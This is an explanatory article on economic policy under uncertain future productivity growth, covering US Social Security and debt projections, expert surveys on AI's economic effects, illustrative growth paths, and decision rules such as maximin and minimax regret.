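# Economic policy when future technological progress is unknown: rules for both stagnation and rapid growth

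## Why an unknown growth rate makes economic policy hard

Policymakers have always had to set taxes, pensions, public borrowing and interest rates without knowing how fast technology will raise output in the years those decisions cover. A person who starts work this year may still be drawing a state pension in the 2080s, and whether the state can pay it depends heavily on how much an hour of work produces by then. For decades economists disagreed mostly over tenths of a percentage point in the growth rate. Now some expect artificial intelligence (AI) to multiply that rate, while others expect it to make hardly any difference.

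### The basic quantities

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff work 100 hours a week and bake 2,000 loaves, their productivity is 20 loaves an hour. If they bake 2,040 loaves in the same hours a year later, productivity has grown by 2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the US figures, makes the same calculation for the whole country, using indexes of output and hours (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Productivity growth is the main source of long-run growth in income per person, since people can only work so many hours.

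The bakery could also get more loaves per hour by buying a second oven, but then the owner has paid for the gain with extra capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when the baker finds a better order of work and gets more bread from the same staff and the same ovens. Economists use TFP as the usual measure of technological progress, though it is a leftover and not a direct reading: the technical notes to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) list efficiency, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses alongside technology itself. The two measures fit together roughly as follows:

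labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workforce skills

Labour productivity in private nonfarm business rose 2.2% in 2025. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 percentage points, extra capital per hour 0.9 and workforce skills 0.4 (the rest is rounding). An investment boom can therefore raise output per hour for a while even if technology does not improve.

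Potential output is the most an economy can produce without inflation rising. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, calls it "the maximum sustainable output of the economy" in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). A bakery that can sustain 2,000 loaves might manage 2,300 in the week before Christmas, but only with overtime, and if it tried to keep that up it would have to raise its prices. Economists can't observe potential output, so they have to estimate it. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. If the bakery sells 1,900 loaves, its gap is −5%.

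The natural rate of interest, written r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If the bank charges the baker 5% on the loan for the second oven and prices rise 2% a year, the loan really costs about 3%. That rate is below r* if it leads bakers everywhere to order ovens faster than the makers can build them, and above r* if it leaves the oven makers idle. Economists also have to estimate r*, which tends to rise when people expect faster productivity growth, because more investments become profitable and households see less need to save. Interest rates in CBO's projections stay above their average of the past decade partly for this reason and partly because the federal debt is larger.

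### How small differences compound

Each year's growth builds on the year before. Income that grows at a rate g for n years multiplies by (1 + g)ⁿ, so 30 years at 1% raise it by 35%, and 30 years at 2% raise it by 81%. A worker who starts on $50,000 ends on about $67,000 at 1% growth and $91,000 at 2%.

After five years, those two workers are only about 5% apart, a gap that a recession or a good year could easily explain. The effect of an error in an assumed growth rate is therefore very hard to see in the first few budgets but very large by the time a young worker retires.

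Total output also depends on how many hours people work. According to BLS figures, nonfarm business output grew 2.5% a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, with 2.1 percentage points coming from productivity and 0.4 from extra hours. Because the population is ageing, extra hours are unlikely to make up the difference if productivity grows more slowly than expected.

### Commitments that rest on a growth rate

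Social Security, the US public pension programme, is the clearest case. Taxes on today's wages pay most of the cost of today's pensions. Receipts rise with wages, while pensions already being paid rise with consumer prices, so the programme's finances improve when real wages (wages after inflation) grow quickly. Its actuaries project costs and income 75 years ahead. For these projections, the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) puts long-run productivity growth in the whole economy at 1.63% a year, with 1.93% and 1.33% as more and less favourable alternatives. Over the 65 years to which they apply, these seemingly close rates would multiply output per hour by 2.9, 3.5 and 2.4 respectively.

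A second unknown is whether wages will keep pace with productivity. The same actuaries expect real wages to grow only 1.14% a year, chiefly because they expect consumer prices to rise faster than the prices of everything the economy produces. Over short periods, real pay can fall even as productivity rises. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.2% while real hourly pay fell 0.1%, according to BLS.

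Congress relied on such an assumption in 1983, when it passed a reform meant to balance Social Security for 75 years. The projections then showed a surplus of 0.02% of taxable payroll, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026). The reform's architects assumed that real wages would grow 1.5% a year, but growth has averaged about 0.9% over the past 20 years, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026). Real wages therefore rose by about 20% over those two decades, instead of the 35% that 1.5% annual growth would have produced. The 75-year balance is now a deficit of 4.42% of taxable payroll, and the combined reserves are projected to run out in 2034, leaving enough income to pay 83% of scheduled benefits. Slow wage growth explains only part of this deterioration.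 The Academy's actuaries also point to widening pay inequality, which moved earnings above the payroll tax cap, and this year's increase in the deficit came mostly from lower expected fertility, lower immigration and the 2025 tax law. Still, the trustees now project that real wages will grow 1.8% a year over the next decade, twice the recent average, so the programme's outlook again depends on faster wage growth.

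Growth affects the public debt ratio more directly, because the ratio is government debt held by the public as a percentage of GDP. CBO (2026) projects that it will rise from 101% in 2026 to 120% in 2036, based on a forecast that real growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027. The administration expects 3.0%, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Ten years of growth at the higher rate would make the economy about 12% larger than in CBO's forecast. The same debt would then be roughly 107% of GDP instead of 120%, before counting any change in tax receipts or interest costs.

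Public investment is hard to plan when future growth is unknown. Engineers who size a railway or a power line for 50 years of use have to make assumptions about incomes and demand at the end of that time. Taxpayers may have to pay for idle capacity if the engineers plan for rapid growth that doesn't come, while the next generation will have to pay for rebuilding if the engineers plan for stagnation and the economy grows quickly.

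At every meeting, central banks judge whether interest rates are too high or too low by comparing output with potential output, and the real interest rate with r*, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Productivity growth affects both potential output and r*, and it is unclear how far r* could move. The Social Security Administration's actuaries assume that the government will eventually pay 2.3% above inflation on new bonds held by Social Security's trust funds. But real rates on long-term Treasury securities averaged 0.85% between 2007 and 2019, and −1.87% from 2020 to 2024.

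None of these decisions can wait until somebody knows the growth rate. A legislature that postpones pension reform has, in effect, chosen the existing tax rates and benefits for another year, and a central bank that leaves its interest rate alone has still set one. The Academy's actuaries also observe that Congress will have more options the sooner it acts. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary on the policy site AI Frontiers, describes each such decision as an implicit bet on one future, whether or not the people making it realise they are betting.

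### The US record

From the late 1940s to 1973, output per hour in American business rose by close to 3% a year. Growth then slowed. The Social Security Administration's figures for the whole economy show 1.1% a year from 1973 to 1979 and 1.4% from 1979 to 1990, though they run a little lower than the business figures because measured productivity in government and non-profit bodies barely grows. Growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s as firms took up computers and the internet, and business productivity rose 3.3% a year between 1997 and 2005. This faster growth ended almost as soon as observers had begun to treat it as normal, and the rate fell to 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. From then to mid-2026 it was 2.1% a year, according to BLS data, exactly the average since 1947. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the same rate for the year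 to the third quarter of 2026, the latest annual figure.

Whether a new period of fast productivity growth has begun is disputed. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts the current trend at 2.5%, which would rival 1997–2005 if it lasted. Longer averages suggest a more modest return to normal after a weak decade, though the Institute's reading may prove right. TFP growth is also consistent with a return to normal. According to BLS, it averaged 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% in 2007–19 and 1.3% in 2000–07. Single quarters are of little help because they vary so widely. Annualized productivity growth was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026 (first published by BLS as 0.3%) and 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

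Each of the periods before 2019 lasted eight years or more, long enough for people to write laws that assumed it would continue. Economists still have not fully explained the slowdown after 2005, which suggests they will struggle to predict the next change in growth.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Economists still use the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but knows from experience what share of them will, and can build the loss into the price. Uncertainty applies to situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count, so people have opinions about the odds but no agreed way to settle who is right.

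Growth over the next year is fairly close to what Knight called risk, because statisticians have many past years to compare it with. CBO can reasonably put a two-thirds chance on real GDP growth of between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026, which is already a wide range. Further ahead, it still puts a two-thirds chance on nominal GDP growing by an average of between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Over those 12 years, nominal GDP would grow by 38% at the low end of that range and 82% at the high end.

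The odds are harder to estimate for growth over 30 years, with a new general technology arriving, because history offers only a handful of comparable episodes and economists disagree about which of them to compare. AI Frontiers' survey of published forecasts found estimates of AI's addition to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty still matters here, even though a finance ministry could pick a set of odds and calculate with it. When experts' odds differ this much, the answer depends largely on whose odds the ministry uses, and the calculation hides that choice.

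### Forecasts, scenarios and rules

Public debate often confuses forecasts, scenarios and policy rules. A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen. CBO (2026) places its own forecasts in "the middle of the range of likely outcomes", assuming that laws do not change, and warns that they are highly uncertain. A scenario is a description of what would follow from an assumed course of events, which need not be likely. A policy rule is a formula or standing law that fixes in advance how a tax, benefit, budget or interest rate responds to events.

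Social Security uses forecasts, scenarios and rules. The actuaries' best estimate of productivity growth, 1.63%, is a forecast, and their alternatives of 1.93% and 1.33% are scenarios. The yearly cost-of-living increase is a rule. The law ties it to a consumer price index, so pensions keep up with prices whether inflation turns out to be 2% or 9%, and no one has to predict which. The payroll tax rate, by contrast, is a fixed number written into law. If unforeseen stagnation leaves wages below the 1983 assumption, the rate stays the same until Congress passes a new law, however large the shortfall.

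### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to plan for growth that does not come. A government that borrows in expectation of a boom, or promises benefits that only a boom could pay for, then has to raise taxes or cut spending when incomes are already weak. The commentary in AI Frontiers warns of debt crises and spiralling inflation. The 1983 reform is a milder example, because its shortfall has built up over four decades and Congress still has time to close it. A central bank makes the same mistake when it overestimates potential output and keeps interest rates too low, as happened in the 1970s.

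The opposite error is to plan for stagnation before a period of rapid growth. The government cuts pensions that a richer workforce could have afforded, or turns down investments that would have paid for themselves. The central bank raises interest rates to cool an economy that had room to expand, leaving people without jobs they could have had. This error attracts less blame because nobody sees the lost output. It can also leave a country unprepared for the growth. If rapid growth comes from machines taking over tasks, many workers may need new jobs or income support at once, but legislators designed the unemployment system for ordinary recessions.

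## Setting the range of growth paths to plan for

A government that wants to avoid both errors has to decide how slow and how fast growth could plausibly be while its commitments last. If the range is too narrow, its rules will fail when growth falls outside it. If the range is too wide, every policy fails somewhere within it, which gives the government little help in choosing one. Analysts build ranges from past growth, expert surveys, official projections and market prices. These ranges agree fairly well for ordinary technological progress, but the effect of AI is harder to estimate because no past case closely resembles it.

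### Ranges from past growth

In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) used GDP per head for 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They smoothed out movements shorter than about 15 years so that recessions and recoveries wouldn't count as changes in trend. They then split each country's path into a worldwide trend, whose growth rate can drift, and the country's own distance from that trend, which may take centuries to close. Projecting both parts forward gives a range of possible paths for GDP per head.

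In the model, US growth per head has a 67% chance of averaging between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over 50 years. Income per head would then be 1.3 times its starting level at the low end and 3.8 times at the high end. Ranges meant to capture 90% of outcomes are typically about five percentage points wide. Over 100 years, the 67% range for the US narrows slightly, to 0.7–2.6%, because good and bad decades partly cancel out.

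Müller and colleagues also checked the model's predictions from earlier starting dates. From 1977 it was too optimistic, and roughly half the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted ranges, measured against the worldwide trend. It did reasonably well from 1987 and 1997. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical models on ten economic variables and found that some of the simplest gave ranges of about the right width at 10 and 25 years. A two-thirds range, for example, has the right width if it contains the outcome about two-thirds of the time.

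Forecasts 50 years ahead can be checked against much less data. Even with 118 years of data, it is hard to estimate how much the trend growth rate drifts, so Müller and colleagues had to start from an assumption about it, and changing that assumption widened or narrowed the range. A model fitted to the years 1900–2017 also cannot allow for a technology unlike anything in those years.

### What experts expect

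Experts can take account of things that have not happened yet. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared an expert survey with a statistical method. Its main result for worldwide growth per head from 2010 to 2100 was a median of 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, growth has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 1.0% and 3.2% a year. Over 90 years, income per head would multiply by 2.4 at the lower rate and by 17 at the higher rate. Both methods showed much more uncertainty than climate researchers had been assuming.

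That work came before the current wave of AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about AI directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

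Respondents gave odds for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast growth both under their own odds for the scenarios and assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets where the researchers report them.

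| Group | Own view, 2025–29 | Own view, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0–4.0%) | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |

The economists surveyed put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expected GDP to grow only slightly faster than its 2.4% a year over the previous five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists their reasons. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, the population is ageing, immigration is falling, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Some economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth,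 since none ever has.

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about growth may really be disagreeing about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about AI capability accounted for 0.3% of the variation, and disagreement about how a given capability would affect growth accounted for 16%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The 0.3% may be too low, because two people who both imagined "rapid progress" could have had quite different capabilities in mind. The survey may also have missed people with extreme views about AI, and Cunningham's argument could still explain why they disagree with the economists.

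The results also call for caution because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the final sample included just two of the well-known economists invited. The forecast entry screen also displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled answers towards it. Even so, the results suggest that a finance ministry that becomes convinced of rapid AI progress should not jump to forecasting explosive growth. Economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 rose from 2.0% in the slow scenario to 3.3% in the rapid one.

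### Official baselines

CBO's central projection assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade, leaving TFP about 1% higher after ten years (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). CBO's reason, quoted by Quartz, is that such technologies "typically take years to integrate into business processes". Even with this boost, CBO expects growth in potential output to slow from 2.1% a year in 2026–30 to 1.8% in 2031–36, because output per worker will grow more slowly.

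Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would assume a bigger boost from AI, though he doesn't think "anybody can know" the real number, Columbia Gorge News reported. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also forecast 2.5% growth, which is higher than most official and private forecasts. Of the nine forecasts the researchers collected for 2025–29, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%.

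The baseline is more useful with CBO's error range around it. CBO's two-thirds range for nominal growth to 2036 is 2.7–5.1% a year. Subtracting 2% inflation gives real growth of roughly 0.7–3.1%, although some of that width reflects uncertainty about inflation. The statistical range for US growth per head, 0.6–2.7% a year, implies a similar range for GDP growth, 0.9–3.0%, if the population grows by 0.3% a year. The match is reassuring about ordinary variation in growth, but both ranges rest largely on the same historical record, so they could easily both be wrong.

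### Interest rates as a market signal

Investors lend money for decades at a time, so their expectations of growth ought to show up in long-term interest rates. Faster expected growth pushes up real rates for the same reasons that it raises r*. A standard formula puts it this way:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption per head, and θ measures how much people dislike consuming less now and more later. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 1.5% gives a real rate of 2.5%, and expected growth of 5% gives 6%.

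Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They added that real rates should also rise if investors expect AI to cause human extinction, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to live to see. Low real rates are therefore evidence against a widespread belief in either rapid growth or extinction. Share prices are harder to interpret, since faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

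Today's interest rates seem too low for investors to be expecting a surge in growth. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that the ten-year Treasury rate will be between 3.5% and 4.8% in 2026, or about 1.5–2.8% after subtracting 2% inflation. But rates would rise only slightly if investors thought rapid growth was unlikely, though possible. If they put a 10% chance on growth of 5% and a 90% chance on 1.8%, their average expectation would be only 0.3 percentage points above 1.8%, and the effect on interest rates would be hard to distinguish from that of a change in government borrowing. Dynan and colleagues also note that AI-driven growth might attract foreign capital, which would hold US rates down. Bond prices are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but they help little in judging whether the chance of it is 2% or 10%.

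### Why some economists expect slow growth and others an explosion

The economist Robert Gordon made the best-known case for slow growth in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Gordon argues that the great inventions of 1870–1970, such as electric light, running water and the internal combustion engine, transformed daily life in ways that can happen only once. In this view, later inventions have changed a narrower part of daily life, while an ageing population and slower gains in education hold growth back further. Gordon expected US output per hour to grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. It has grown faster so far, at least in the business sector, where it has risen by 2.1% a year since late 2019.

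Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gave a more general reason in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated growth as the product of two things:

growth = number of researchers × growth produced per researcher

US growth has not risen over the long run, although the number of researchers has risen enormously, so each researcher must be adding less to growth. Bloom and coauthors estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density came to require over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A country with an ageing population can't keep doubling its research workforce, so growth will eventually slow unless something can substitute for human researchers.

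AI might be that substitute, in which case it might only keep growth at its current rate. Dynan and colleagues report that Jones (2026) found output per head grew at a roughly steady rate through a century and a half of major inventions. That steady growth fits poorly with the expectation that AI will transform growth, and also with Gordon's expectation of stagnation.

Jones also stresses bottlenecks. Many tasks depend on one another, so the tasks that don't improve limit how much an economy gains from getting much better at the others. Suppose tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), and machines make tasks that account for a share s of costs practically free. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating a third of tasks, by cost, makes the economy 1.5 times as large, which adds about two percentage points to annual growth if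 it takes 20 years. Automating 90% makes it ten times as large, and the limit disappears when s reaches 100%.

The case for explosive growth starts from that last possibility. Today, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter, because there are too few people to work with the extra machines. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, and the extra output could pay for more machines. If they also did the research, each generation of machines would be better than the last. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) and found that the growth rate itself can keep rising. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed the objections in 2024 and, according to Karger and colleagues, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone builds AI able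 to replace human labour broadly. Regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling such systems could all prevent explosive growth.

The two camps therefore disagree about whether machines will be able to take over nearly every essential task, including research. Past experience can't settle this, because people remained essential after the arrival of electricity and computers. The camps also disagree about whether machines will be used for the jobs they can do. Licensing rules, liability law and old habits may prevent it, and AI Frontiers gives the example of software that reads medical scans.

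These assumptions lead to very different growth figures. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while one of Korinek's scenarios has growth of 18% a year. These yearly rates differ about 250-fold. AI Frontiers gives the difference as 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's figure for one year. Other estimates are much closer to Acemoglu's than to Korinek's. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, for example, estimate a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

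### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster since 2010, overestimated productivity growth for more than a decade. Output per hour had grown by roughly 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Office repeatedly predicted a return to something near that rate. Productivity grew by only about half a percent a year over the 2010s. The Office treated the slowdown as temporary each time because the record of faster growth was much longer. In November 2025 it cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, which worsened the outlook for the public finances.

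AI forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, predicting too little progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July.

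These records concern different things, so it would be a mistake to correct a GDP forecast by the size of the errors in capability forecasts. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Todd's results still bear on growth, because they are a reason to put more weight on rapid AI progress than the 14% that economists gave it in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Respondents to a related survey in February 2026 had already raised their odds of rapid progress, but their forecasts for the economy hardly changed.

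### Four growth paths

A finance ministry can't test every growth rate between zero and 30%, so it needs a few that are far enough apart to expose different weaknesses in its policies. Four illustrative paths cover most of the ground:

| Growth path | Real GDP growth per year | GDP after 30 years (start = 1) | Years for GDP to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 1.0% | 1.35 | 70 |
| Baseline | 1.8% | 1.71 | 39 |
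| Boom | 2.8% | 2.29 | 25 |
| Surge | 5.0% | 4.32 | 14 |

The stagnation path lies near the bottom of the statistical range and roughly matches what Gordon's productivity forecast would imply if total working hours fell slightly. Japan has grown more slowly than that since the early 1990s. The baseline path carries forward CBO's average growth rate for 2027–36. The boom path is one percentage point faster than the baseline, close to the top of the statistical range and a little below the administration's forecast of 3.0%.

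In modern history, the US economy has never grown as fast as in the surge path for so long. Even in the postwar boom from 1951 to 1973, growth averaged about 4.1%. The path is close to the AI experts' median forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, and well within the economists' range for the same case. The highest published forecast is far above it. Growth of 30% a year would make the economy about 2,600 times as large after 30 years, and it is doubtful whether GDP or the existing tax system would still mean much by then. Legislators can't sensibly set a pension formula for that world, but they can check that their rules don't produce absurd results if growth leaves the tested range.

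Assuming constant growth is a simplification. The US boom of 1997–2005 lasted eight years, and a country may well spend ten years on one path before moving to another. A surge that begins in 2045 would come too late for many people who retire before then.

### Who receives the income

Dynan and colleagues vary the distribution of income as well as growth, because two economies can grow at the same rate and leave workers in very different positions. In their mildest scenario, TFP grows by an extra 0.5 percentage points a year and everyone's income rises in proportion, which makes GDP 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. In the second, growth is the same but all the additional income goes to the best-off fifth of the population. The third adds job losses, and displaced workers struggle to get the new jobs that emerge. In the most extreme scenario, TFP grows by an extra percentage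 point a year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the gains go to owners of capital in the top fifth.

Each of the four growth paths can also have a shared version, in which wages keep pace with output, and a concentrated version, in which most of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Workers received about 55.5% of US output in 2025, according to Karger and colleagues. If that share held on the boom path, total labour income after 30 years would be 2.29 times its starting level. If the share fell to 40%, the level AI experts expect by 2050 under rapid progress, labour income would be 1.65 times its starting level. Workers as a group would then earn less than on the baseline path with an unchanged share, even though the economy would be a third larger.

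The surveyed economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make US GDP in 2050 about 25% larger than they otherwise expect. But they forecast a median household income of $100,000 in that case, only 7% above the $93,175 they otherwise expect. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023. If these forecasts are roughly right, a tax or benefit rule tied to GDP would give very different results from one tied to median income.

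### Whether to attach probabilities

Climate economists have faced the same choice. From 2010 the US government estimated the cost of carbon emissions with five economic scenarios, which critics said did not cover the real uncertainty. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* replaced them with probability distributions for population, economic growth and emissions. One good reason to use probabilities is that people who see four paths without odds tend to treat them as equally likely or choose one in the middle. A government deciding how much to spend on insurance against stagnation also needs some idea of how likely stagnation is.

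Dynan and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their AI scenarios, saying that doing so seems "exceedingly difficult". The difficulty is mostly in setting the odds of the surge. Suppose one adviser puts the chances of stagnation, baseline, boom and surge at 20%, 55%, 22% and 3%. Average GDP after 30 years is then 1.84 times its starting level. A second adviser agrees about stagnation and the boom but moves 17 points from the baseline to the surge, which raises the average to 2.29 times, the same as on the boom path. Both advisers still have the baseline as their median forecast. No existing record could show which of them is right, but a budget planned around the second adviser's average would be very different from one planned around the first's.

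A reasonable compromise is to use odds where there is a record to support them. Past growth gives a fair idea of how likely the US is to end up near stagnation, the baseline or an ordinary boom. For the surge, which has no such record, a ministry can run its calculations with several probabilities, publish all the results and see whether the choice of policy changes. If the same policy comes out ahead at 3% and at 20%, the ministry doesn't need to decide which probability is right. Otherwise, the legislature should at least know that its decision depends on a probability nobody can check.

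## Choosing a standard for judging policies when the odds are disputed

A government that can't settle the odds of a growth surge still has to pass a budget. Even if its advisers agreed on what each policy would achieve on every growth path, it would need a standard for choosing among the policies. Economists and statisticians have proposed several standards, which can rank the same policies in quite different orders.

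### The trouble with planning for one forecast

The economist Charles Manski has argued for years against the easiest course, which is to choose the best policy for the central forecast. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) complained that analysts regularly state the effects of policies as exact numbers even when they rest on poorly supported assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) blames incentives, because researchers win credit for strong findings and the public wants simple answers.

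Manski lists six forms of false certainty, including faulty logic and advocacy passed off as science. Two others are easy to find in growth forecasting. "Dueling certitudes" are contradictory predictions based on different assumptions. CBO's 1.8% growth forecast and the White House's 3.0% forecast become dueling certitudes when politicians quote them without their ranges. "Wishful extrapolation" extends past experience further than is justified. The UK forecasts that kept predicting a return to 2% productivity growth came to look like an example.

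Manski wants analysts to start from assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, report the range of outcomes they allow, and then show how each further assumption narrows it. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, but fewer people will believe it. CBO already does part of this by publishing ranges for growth, so the complaint applies more to people who use its forecasts and leave out the ranges.

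A budget needs a single figure for expected revenue, but a ministry can assume 1.8% growth in its accounts without choosing the policy that is best only at 1.8%. Manski concludes that if a ministry considers several growth rates plausible and no policy is best at all of them, it can't call any choice optimal, only reasonable by a stated standard.

### Four standards applied to one choice

Suppose a finance ministry is considering whether to borrow now and spend ahead of the growth it hopes for, hold the budget steady, or save now by cutting the deficit. The invented payoffs below show how well off the country ends up on three of the growth paths, and the last three columns apply different standards to them.

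| Policy | Stagnation | Baseline | Surge | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow now | −8 | 3 | 10 | −8 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Hold steady | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Save now | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2.9 |

Nearly everyone agrees that the first step is to drop any policy if another does at least as well on every path and better on at least one. A plan with outcomes of −1, 4 and 6 would be dropped because holding steady is at least as good on every path. This step eliminates none of the three policies in the table, so the ministry has to choose a standard.

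Expected value weights each payoff by its probability and adds the results. An adviser who is convinced that rapid growth is coming might put the odds of stagnation, baseline and surge at 10%, 20% and 70%. Borrowing then has an expected value of 0.1 × (−8) + 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 6.8, the highest of the three policies.

The maximin rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case, whatever the odds. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for situations where nobody knows the probabilities. Under this rule the ministry would save, because the worst result of saving is 2.

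Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best that any available policy could have achieved on the same path. In a surge, for example, holding steady pays 6 and borrowing pays 10, so the regret from holding steady is 4. The ministry finds the largest regret for each policy and chooses the policy for which it is smallest:

regret = best payoff available on that path − payoff of the chosen policy

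Holding steady has the smallest maximum regret, at 4 points. Borrowing could leave the country 10 points worse off than under the best policy if there is a stagnation, and saving could leave it 7 points worse off if there is a surge.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any policy that is good enough on every path. It's the usual standard in robust decision making, a procedure that tests policies in many simulated futures. The result depends on the floor, the lowest outcome the ministry will accept on any path. At a floor of 0, both holding steady and saving pass, so the ministry needs another reason to choose between them. At a floor of 2 only saving passes, and at 3 no policy does. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, warns that it may be impossible to find one policy that works well on most paths, so a demanding floor can leave a government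 with no policy that passes.

### Maximin and the choice of worst case

Maximin doesn't use probabilities, but someone still has to decide which disasters to include in the table. Suppose the ministry adds a war, in which borrowing scores −30, holding steady −31 and saving −32. Maximin now favours borrowing, which it previously ranked last, because borrowing does one point better than holding steady in a catastrophe that no budget policy could do much about. Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe this weakness in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Minimax regret avoids it here, since the regrets in the war are only 0, 1 and 2.

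Maximin can also make evidence irrelevant. In an example from *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), each person's welfare runs from 0 to 1, and a vote shows how many people prefer a new policy but not how much they would gain. In the worst case, the supporters gain almost nothing and the opponents lose everything. Maximin therefore keeps the existing policy even if 95% of people vote against it. Minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share of people voting for it is larger than average welfare under the existing one. If that average is 0.5, a 60% vote is enough.

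The economist Lars Svensson objected that very unlikely models can determine the policy. Barlevy replies that a policymaker who can't assign odds can't call the worst case unlikely. A policy that is best in the worst case will also usually do fairly well in similar cases. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, compared four models that the European Central Bank used and found that the minimax policy lowered expected performance only moderately. However, the policy was weighted heavily towards one of the four models, as Svensson's objection would suggest.

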